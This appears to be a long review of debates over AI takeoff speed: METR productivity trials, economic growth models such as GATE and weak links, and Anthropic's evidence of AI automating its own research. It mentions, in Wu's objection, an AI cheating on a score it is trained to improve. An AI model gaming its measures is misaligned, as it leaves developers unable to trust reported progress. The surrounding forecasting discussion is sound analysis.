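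The results were also harder to interpret because programmers struggled to record their time when they worked on something else while an agent was running. Some chose different tasks because agents were good at them, so an hour saved may be worth less than it seems. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, uses assumptions chosen to favour a large speed-up and estimates one of about 20 percent. That estimate doesn't settle how much AI helps the people who refused to take part, who are probably the heaviest users.

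METR has considered shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks, and records of how people use coding agents. In the meantime it has relied partly on surveys. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was running the trial in which AI slowed people down. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

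The programmers in the first trial overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. If the people in the survey did the same, a reported threefold speed-up would really be about twofold, the same figure Kokotajlo used for engineers at AI companies in his August 2026 forecast. The slowdown found in the trial was out of date within a year. There is still good reason to distrust self-reported uplift, and forecasters rely on such reports more than they did in 2025.

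### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4, and many people were disappointed. Some took the launch as a sign that progress was slowing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had moved closer to the pair's sceptical view because of the disappointment might have misunderstood that view. It was about how quickly society can absorb AI, and one model's reception is weak evidence of that.

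Despite the reception, METR's time horizon for GPT-5 was on the fast trend that began in 2024. GPT-5 was a large improvement over GPT-4 but a small one over the latest models, because several had come out in between, including o3 only four months earlier. The launch also did not show that bigger training runs had stopped working, since OpenAI had probably used less computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

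The expected slowdown did not happen, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at the same pace. Of the reasons for expecting slower progress in 2025, this one had the least evidence.

### Karpathy's decade of agents

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, was a more persuasive sceptic because he had built such systems himself. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the industry was over-predicting and that good agents would take about ten years. When Patel asked what would take so long, he answered, "Actually making it work." In a retrospective included in Longterm Wiki's *AI 2027, 6 Months Later*, the forecasting company FutureSearch judged Karpathy's view a better argument against short timelines, for experts, than its own.

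FutureSearch's own argument was that a fast takeoff required at least one leading company to spend most of its resources on AI for internal research, and in late 2025 only Anthropic seemed to be concentrating on that. OpenAI was adding shopping features and a video app. But commercial success did not keep OpenAI from using AI heavily in its own research. Among its researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 a day by the end of August.

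Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months. According to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), he wrote in late December 2025 that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. By March 2026 he had almost stopped writing code by hand, and in May he joined Anthropic's pre-training team.

In October 2026 Karpathy sorted the world's people by how much of AI they had seen. He guessed that about six billion had barely used a language model, one to two billion used free chatbots occasionally, about 20 million used the best commercial models for serious technical work, and about 5,000 had access to the strongest systems inside the labs. People in the last group could watch thousands of agents work together for weeks on large software projects. 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂* reports that he explained the gap partly by where the models had improved. They had improved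 most at work that pays well and that a computer can check, such as programming, and less at writing and everyday advice.

Karpathy's 2025 forecast was badly wrong about programming, and this was clear after about two months. The forecast may still hold for other work. He said he understood why friends outside technical fields found AI of little use in their jobs, and an agent that can handle any office job may still be years away. But a takeoff driven by software research could start well before then.

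### Learning on the job

Patel himself had made a more specific case for slower progress in June 2025. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) describes the more than one hundred hours he spent trying to get language models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten, but it bothered him more that they never got better with practice, as his human editors had. A model could pick up his preferences partway through a session, but it lost them when the session ended.

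He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes, which could never be good enough. He concluded that if AI progress had stopped that day, AI would have replaced less than a quarter of white-collar employment, even with much more training data.

Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do all the taxes for his small business, including chasing up missing receipts. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He thought training computation could not keep growing fourfold a year after 2030, so if AGI didn't arrive this decade, it might take much longer.

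His dates were later than many of his guests', but he did not expect a gentle takeoff. Copies of a model that could learn on the job could pool what they learned, so a single system would in effect be practising every job in the economy at once. It might quickly become superintelligent even without better algorithms. He did expect some warning, because companies would release a broken early version first.

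### Why Patel changed his mind

In early 2026 Patel would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He now thinks AI that matches the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and perhaps only months.

He still doubted that models could learn on the job. He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but "it can't be my video editor". However, he had changed his mind about how much AI research needs that kind of learning, mainly because of evidence from mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems. In 2025 they won Olympiad gold, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

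Toby Ord had pointed out that AI was starting to automate proof but showed very little sign of asking powerful questions or discovering new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also argued that they matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth less to them than a good new concept. AI companies mostly want to know which methods work, so an AI that persistently tries combinations of known ideas would be much more valuable to them. His example was the transformer, which the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier from existing ideas.

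Patel expects automated research to compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6, about six years' worth, into a single year. In Forethought's simulations, compressing three years of progress into one was only slightly more likely than not, and compressing ten was unlikely. Patel therefore expects an outcome that Forethought treated as one of several possibilities.

Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel and his general manager, Max Farrens, went through the replies. One reader who used AI at work every day said he saw nothing like this and asked whether Patel had a real job. Patel agreed that AI was still worse than people at almost everything, and said he had been making that point for a year and a half. His claim was about a narrow ability, AI research, whose results would then improve everything else.

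Cindy Wu made a stronger objection. Before an AI can improve a score, someone has to define one that measures the right thing and that the AI cannot cheat on. She thought that turning vague ideas of intelligence into such scores, and collecting the data for them, was most of the work of building AGI. Patel answered with examples of general scores:

- how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training
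- how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game
- how many open mathematical problems it solves
- whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

He added that improvements in learning methods tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and both proved useful far beyond those uses.

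Patel had tested the role of data in an experiment with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that the data explained more of the improvement in pre-training. Most of the gains from data came from better filtering and model-generated text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without being experts in any other subject. If so, automated researchers could do this work too.

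The experiment answers only part of Wu's objection. It covers pre-training, while much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, where people have to design the problems and the checks. A good prediction score is also an imperfect guide to ability, as OpenAI found with GPT-4. And models did badly when METR asked them to design new evaluations, which is close to the work Wu described. Patel is probably right that AI research has more checkable goals than most work, but the main uncertainty in his forecast is how much of the remaining work AI can do.

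Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had expected fast progress, welcomed such changes of mind but thought they were months late. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he asked what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, given what the companies were already saying about their own pace. The criticism is only partly fair to Patel, who said he had been revising his views for three months and who relied on mathematical results from that autumn. Some people Patel respects moved less. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 about a 20 percent chance.

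### AI as a normal technology

The argument for slower expectations that has lasted best is that a technology changes society only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word did not imply that AI was minor. They rejected treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own.

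Davidson had similarly distinguished a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact in 2023. Evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor on impact. Microsoft estimated that 18.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网. The share was 73.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates but averaged 16.2 percent across the poorer countries of the global South. Many of those users mainly ask a chatbot for help with simple tasks, such as writing an email.

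Slow adoption elsewhere does little to prevent a software intelligence explosion, though, because that would need only a few AI companies to adopt their own tools. OpenAI's researchers were spending far more on them after a single summer. Narayanan (2026) allowed for this in a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he said the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still argued that nothing a company achieved in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

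In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in November and made recursive self-improvement central to its work. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will limit the pace of social change more than AI capabilities will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They think the useful question is how to make the trials faster, and they accuse both AI enthusiasts and defenders of existing institutions of neglecting it.

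Kapoor and colleagues also share Patel's premise that AI does far better on work that a computer can check, and describe a "growing chasm" between that and open-ended work. Patel puts most of AI research on the checkable side. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by having leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers on it, which expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected". The rejections are good evidence that agents could not yet run whole projects of that kind, but weaker evidence against Patel, because an AI company can benefit from a better training method without a publishable paper about it. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly as models improve.

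## The argument that the whole economy, not AI research, will drive acceleration

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to limit AI's effect on society. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also think most of AI's impact will come through ordinary work outside the AI companies, but they expect it to lead to extremely fast economic growth. Their *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI in March 2025, argues against the view that AI will benefit the world mainly by doing research, which they attribute to Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) gave a strong version of that view the same month in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

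### How much growth comes from research

Erdil and Barnett began with American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. They asked how much of that growth came from research and development. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the contribution of privately funded research, and the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the contribution of public research.

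| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More capital, such as machines and buildings, per worker | About 0.95 | 50 percent |
| Private research | 0.2 | 10 percent |
| Public research | 0.2 | 10 percent |
| Everything else, including better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge | About 0.55 | 30 percent |

Capital contributed about five times as much as private research, and the United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on research. Labour matters more than either. A 1 percent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, which Erdil and Barnett put at roughly five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in research. Employers also spend about 20 times more on labour overall than on researchers. So a company with AI that can do any job would make most of its money from ordinary jobs.

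Some economists think official figures understate how much research contributes to growth. Erdil and Barnett answered that even if research caused all the growth in total factor productivity (the growth that extra capital and labour don't explain), its effect on output would be only about half that of labour. Technology still matters in their argument, but inventors need equipment, infrastructure and people to build and distribute what they invent, so automating that work would speed up technology too.

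The table probably understates research's contribution, though. In standard growth theory, companies keep adding machines per worker only because better technology makes the extra machines worth buying. Attributing that added capital to technology would raise research's share of growth from about a fifth to half, because research accounts for half of the growth in total factor productivity. The figures also come from a period when the number of researchers grew slowly compared with what automation might allow. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow 100-fold. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, the current pace of efficiency gains alone would expand the AI research workforce that much within months or years.

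### The order in which AI takes over jobs

Erdil and Barnett also doubted that AI would "first automate science, then automate everything else". Of the 14 tasks that an official American survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only 6. It was enough for only one of the five most important tasks. The others involved handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or planning long studies. They also had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations, which showed a similar mixture of reasoning, complicated computer use and physical work. They argued that by the time AI could do all of this, it could already do a large share of ordinary jobs.

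Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. For AI research, Erdil and Barnett argued mainly from the shortage of chips for experiments. They pointed out that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7 in American manufacturing, and that an elasticity that low in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. They acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research.

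They called their alternative a "general automation explosion". In this scenario, AI companies buy more chips, their systems learn to do more kinds of work, and several disruptive waves of automation change the labour market and public opinion before growth or science accelerates dramatically. The order of events has so far fit their account less well than they expected. Models have improved most at programming and mathematics, and are much weaker at using a computer through its screen, as many office jobs require. But many programmers work outside AI research, so progress in programming fits both accounts.

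### Epoch AI's GATE model

Growth can accelerate without a research explosion because companies can manufacture AI workers. If a 1 percent increase in labour raises output by 0.6 percent and a 1 percent increase in capital raises it by 0.4 percent, doubling the machines alone raises output by only 32 percent. Doubling the workforce too doubles output, and companies can invest the extra output in more machines and AI workers. If producers also learn from experience, output more than doubles and growth speeds up.

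Erdil started a project at Epoch AI to model this process, and the institute published the result as Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Each round of the model has four steps:

1. The world invests in chips and in research on better chips and algorithms.
2. Some of the chips train AI. More computation in training, or more for each answer, lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy.
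3. The remaining chips run AI workers, which produce goods and services together with people, machines and natural resources.
4. People consume part of the output and invest the rest, some of it in AI.

GATE assumes that an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to make a typical household as well off as possible over its lifetime. Under these assumptions, investment in computing rises above 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025. AI can do most tasks within two decades, and the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its usual rate of about 3 percent a year during automation.

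Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that fast growth came sooner in the model than they had expected. Growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year when it has automated 50 to 70 percent. They then made the model more cautious by assuming that AI developers capture less of the value they create, investors are unsure how much work AI could ever do, and people who lose their work to AI cannot switch to other tasks. With 40 percent of tasks automated, growth was still 12 percent a year, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia in the twentieth century.

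The model's short-term results are far from reality. With its standard settings, growth reaches 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output, because wages worldwide total about $50 trillion a year and automating all that work sooner is worth an enormous investment. Adding the first two cautions lowers the planner's initial investment only to about 15 percent of world output. Real spending was a small fraction of that, and Potlogea and Ho could not tell which of several possible explanations mattered most. They took the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but acknowledged that investors might see problems the model leaves out.

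One such problem is physical work. GATE assumes that AI can replace people at every task without robots or other extra equipment, which may make its growth forecasts too high. It also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which may make them too low. Greenblatt, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought it modeled how revenue from automation would pay for chip factories better than earlier takeoff models did. Another reviewer, the economist Ben Golub, called some of its cost assumptions controversial but valued it as "a starting point to argue about".

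GATE cannot be used to settle whether AI research or the wider economy would drive a takeoff. In the model, software can improve rapidly only if the whole economy also grows by something like 1,000 percent a year. Potlogea and Ho therefore say that GATE rules out a software explosion as people usually describe it, in which AI improves quickly while the economy barely changes.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, accepts that AI may keep improving very quickly but expects the economy to respond slowly. He argues that production depends on many tasks, and that the ones that improve least, which he calls weak links, hold back the rest.

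For example, suppose an economy has two tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so that total output is 1/(1/A + 1/B), where A and B are the amounts of each task. People start by producing two units of each, and then AI takes over task A.

| Task A | Task B, done by people | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.82 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2 |
| Unlimited, after everyone moves to task B | 4 | 4 |

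Total output can never exceed the amount of task B that gets done. Moving workers to task B raises that limit, but only automating task B removes it.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) applies the idea to software, which makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. Unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. He also notes that a modern phone has 100 million times as many transistors as an early-1970s computer, yet American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year. In another of his calculations, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by only 19 percent.

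That result depends heavily on the elasticity. If tasks that earn a share s of income become unlimited and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity. If s is one half, output rises 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.2, doubles at 0.5 (the value that fits the software example), and nearly triples at about 0.6 (GATE's standard setting). These gains happen only once, so lasting acceleration requires AI to keep taking over the remaining tasks.

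Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, used American history to estimate how quickly that might happen. They found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, with machines and people still improving at their historical rates, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the gain came from giving machines new tasks. Their evidence on which tasks were automated, and when, is rough because they got it by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic".

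They then simulated the future, letting automation produce new ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy progress like the computer industry, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even this fast case, in which growth reaches 13 percent in 2040, assumes automation will happen later than it will. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent by then. Weak links are a good reason to doubt that excellent software alone would transform the economy, but Jones's dates depend on how quickly AI can take over the remaining tasks. The history of the computer industry is limited evidence about that speed, because computers never did the work of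 the people who designed them. Jones expects AI to change the world much more over 30 years than the internet did.

### The industrial explosion

Researchers at Forethought expect the physical economy to accelerate as well, but after AI research does. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this later phase an industrial explosion. In their account, AI first matches people at intellectual work and speeds up technology, and then robots and factories produce more robots and factories with little human labour.

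In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the industrial explosion into three phases. At first, AI tells human workers what to build and how. Later, machines make copies of themselves without human help. Finally, factories build products atom by atom.

Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. A second robot factory can be a copy of the first, but each improvement in an algorithm needs a new idea, and ideas get harder to find. This fits Forethought's earlier estimate that chip production was more likely than software to sustain acceleration by itself. Factories still need metal, energy and land, so natural resources would eventually limit the process.

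The two researchers also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week, the fast end of the range Hanson guessed from historical growth rates. At that pace, output would increase a thousandfold in ten weeks. Such growth could last only briefly, but it would be much faster than anything Erdil and Barnett described. Both accounts rely on automated labour and reinvestment, but they differ over whether a research explosion would come first.

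### An explosion inside one company

The growth accounting is good evidence about where AI would create the most economic value, but it doesn't rule out AI research driving acceleration. A software explosion could produce far more capable AI before having much effect on economic output.

Chan and colleagues argue that AI companies may automate their own research before most other work because it is mainly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and the companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it. Automating it would also give a company a major advantage over its rivals. Erdil and Barnett had argued that companies have less reason to automate research because most of its benefits go to others, but this applies less to a company whose main product is AI.

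Software also has the fastest feedback loop, because a company can use a better model to help build the next one almost immediately. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. Because companies use their newest systems internally first, outsiders might not see how much of the research AI was doing. Steady economic statistics would then be weak evidence that AI research wasn't accelerating.

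This reply works only if the company can make progress without many more chips, which is the main point Erdil and Barnett dispute. Chan and colleagues also accept part of the argument about the wider economy, acknowledging that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much because scientists would still have to run experiments, manufacturers would need new supplies of specialised materials, and companies would have to comply with regulation.

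### Erdil's forecasts and the November 2026 conversation

Erdil expected rapid growth and the automation of remote work later than most others in the debate. While he was at Epoch AI, his median date for American economic growth to exceed 5 percent a year was between 2055 and 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. In April 2025 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI able to do everything a remote worker does would arrive around 2045. Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at the automation start-up Mechanize, expected it about five years sooner.

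According to the podcast description reproduced in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, neither guest thinks an intelligence explosion is plausible, but both expect the economy eventually to double every year or two. Erdil had a late timeline but expected very fast growth once AI could do most work. Doubling every year is the growth rate that Christiano's test uses to mark a takeoff.

By 27 November 2026, when Patel published a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo, Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind and his views had changed a lot. He put the chance of a software-driven explosion over the next three years at 10 to 20 percent. Patel summarised Erdil's estimate of the chance that AI would be better than any human expert before 2029 as around 20 percent, while Kokotajlo's was more than 50 percent. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, five years earlier than the date he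 gave in April 2025 for the automation of remote work. Full automation may also include physical work, in which case his forecast moved by more than five years.

Erdil named the software explosion as the main disagreement. He said the evidence was too weak to be confident that AI could produce something like ten years of progress in six months by making better use of a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Kokotajlo thought AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He expected weaknesses, such as how much data models need to learn, to disappear relatively quickly.

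The remaining gap is smaller than it sounds. Erdil puts the probability of an explosion at 20 percent, so evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would bring him to 50 percent. This probability was his biggest disagreement with Kokotajlo, and it is also where his view has changed most. They agreed that even the lower probability was high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if managing superintelligence might need a global treaty.

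They still expect very different things from 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.

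## Coding agents and the automation of research engineering

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether AI could take over research inside an AI company and then speed it up. By autumn 2026 there was direct evidence, mostly from Anthropic, of how much of that research AI had already taken over. AI wrote most of Anthropic's code and ran experiments well, but it was weaker at deciding what was worth working on.

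### From suggestions to delegated work

Until 2025, programmers who used AI mostly copied snippets from a chatbot into their own files. A coding agent reads and edits the files directly, runs the code, looks at the errors and tries again. Anthropic launched its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, when Claude was writing a few percent of the code the company added to its main codebase. By May 2026 the share was over 80 percent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

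Three models changed many minds. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, shortly before Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and Todd thought it was clearly better at practical tasks. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. In its first weeks, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software. Early testers told Anthropic that, for the first time, they could leave a model alone on a job lasting many hours.

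Anthropic reported that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years, mostly because fixing other people's bugs means learning a lot of unfamiliar code.

Anthropic gives each new model the same task of making a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so a 52-fold gain is not a realistic expectation for a real training run, but the comparison between models is fair.

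Both jobs were easy to check. Engineers could count the remaining errors, and the faster program had to pass the same correctness tests as the original. An agent can therefore try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that work.

The amount of code engineers produce is a poor measure of how much AI helps them. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research had guessed in autumn 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. People also have to review the code, and at Anthropic this review became a new bottleneck.

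### Engineering and research judgement

Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means deciding which experiments to run and what the results show. Its evidence is strongest for engineering. Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended problems staff gave it rose from 26 to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026. Another copy of Claude scored the sessions, counting one as successful if Claude clearly finished the job without needing correction, so some sessions counted as successes could contain unnoticed mistakes.

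Claude can also run a series of experiments toward a goal set by someone else. In one project, Anthropic asked whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, then looked for a way to close it by training the strong model with only the weak model's supervision. Two people closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

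The evidence on judgement is more mixed. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down a wrong path, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A judge that could see how the session ended preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

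Models also do worse than people at judging whole projects. In August 2026 Anthropic published TASTE, a test made up of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers pick the same proposal as the answer key 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 did so 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent.

### A quarter of the work

Anthropic's September 2026 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures meant to show the public how far AI is building its own successors. The figures use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works entirely by itself. At level 3 people and AI collaborate. At level 4 people set a high-level goal, AI does most of the work from start to finish, and people supervise, check and make the final decisions.

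吕 (2026) reported in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* that 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development was at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. In one example of level 4, an engineer gives Claude the error report from an overnight data pipeline failure and asks for a fix. Claude finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline and explains what it did. About 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering inside the company at any moment.

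The rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months is very fast, but Anthropic acknowledges that the line between levels 3 and 4 is subjective, and a modest improvement can move many tasks up a level at once. The effect on speed is also smaller than the share suggests. If AI did 26 percent of the work by itself and people spent all their time on the rest, output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. People still spend time supervising at level 4, which lowers this figure, while AI help with the other tasks raises it.

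OpenAI's agents have a similar weakness. 吕 reports that they find deciding what to do the hardest part, and that people often have to step in on tasks longer than four hours. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### TasteVal

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend heavily on research taste, which forecasters had estimated mostly by guesswork. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured part of it directly. They wanted to test skill at designing experiments separately from skill at programming, so they split the work between two agents:

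1. The researcher, which is either the model under test or a human expert, receives a problem. One example is choosing which tenth of a large pool of web text, in nine languages, to train a small model on.
2. The researcher describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the result.
3. The researcher designs the next experiment, and the cycle continues until the chip has been busy for 40 hours or 120 hours have passed.
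4. Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much chip time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2, which is as useful as having a chip twice as fast.

They wrote eight new problems and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. They recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. The experts had at least 4 paid hours to read up on the subject and could not use AI to design experiments.

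The compute multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 0.07 for o1 and 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It doubled every 14 months until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and every 3 months after that. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert, counting salaries and chip time.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how much chip time each researcher had used. By this measure, the models' scores relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear change in December 2025. Recent models reach an expert's result much sooner, but their best results have not been improving any faster. The two measures can differ when a problem has diminishing returns, since a slightly better score may then take many more hours of chip time. The compute multiplier is more relevant to whether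 a shortage of chips would stall an explosion, because it measures how much more could be done with the same chips.

The strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant, and the human experts had been able to see their scores. The test is still relevant because real research often lacks a clean score.

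None of the 540 classified final submissions contained a truly new idea. Most combined published methods or adjusted the settings of one. The experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72 percent combined existing methods, 20 percent adjusted settings and 8 percent modified a method. The result may therefore give little reassurance to people who think an intelligence explosion requires original ideas. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, so the test is weak evidence of who would do better over a year.

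Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings. The chance that improving taste alone could make progress accelerate rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The result would imply a faster and earlier takeoff. They also added taste to the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who had found that the feedback from AI to AI research was about 60 percent as strong as it needed to be to sustain itself. With taste included, the feedback would sustain itself in a fully automated lab under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues considered plausible. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, the feedback would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions.

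They call these naive extrapolations because they assume that the skills TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing which problems to solve, improve just as fast. The results from TASTE and from METR's tests of evaluation design give reasons to doubt that assumption. TasteVal is good evidence that AI can run a tightly defined research project more efficiently than most experts, but weaker evidence that it can run a research programme.

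### What staff say about their own speed

None of these tests measures how much faster a company's researchers work. For most of 2026, the best-known evidence came from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, published in system cards, the documents it releases about each model. In February, the median respondent thought Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. In March, 130 employees answered a poll about Mythos Preview, and the typical estimate was about four times as productive.

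In a separate survey of 18 researchers, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it even odds of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Nobody had thought this was possible for Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that further discussion would lower these numbers.

METR criticised this kind of evidence in May, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. The report used a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR thought the survey was weak evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing needed to change. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR's own trials had shown that people are bad at judging their uplift from AI. METR agreed that the risk was very low,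 but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

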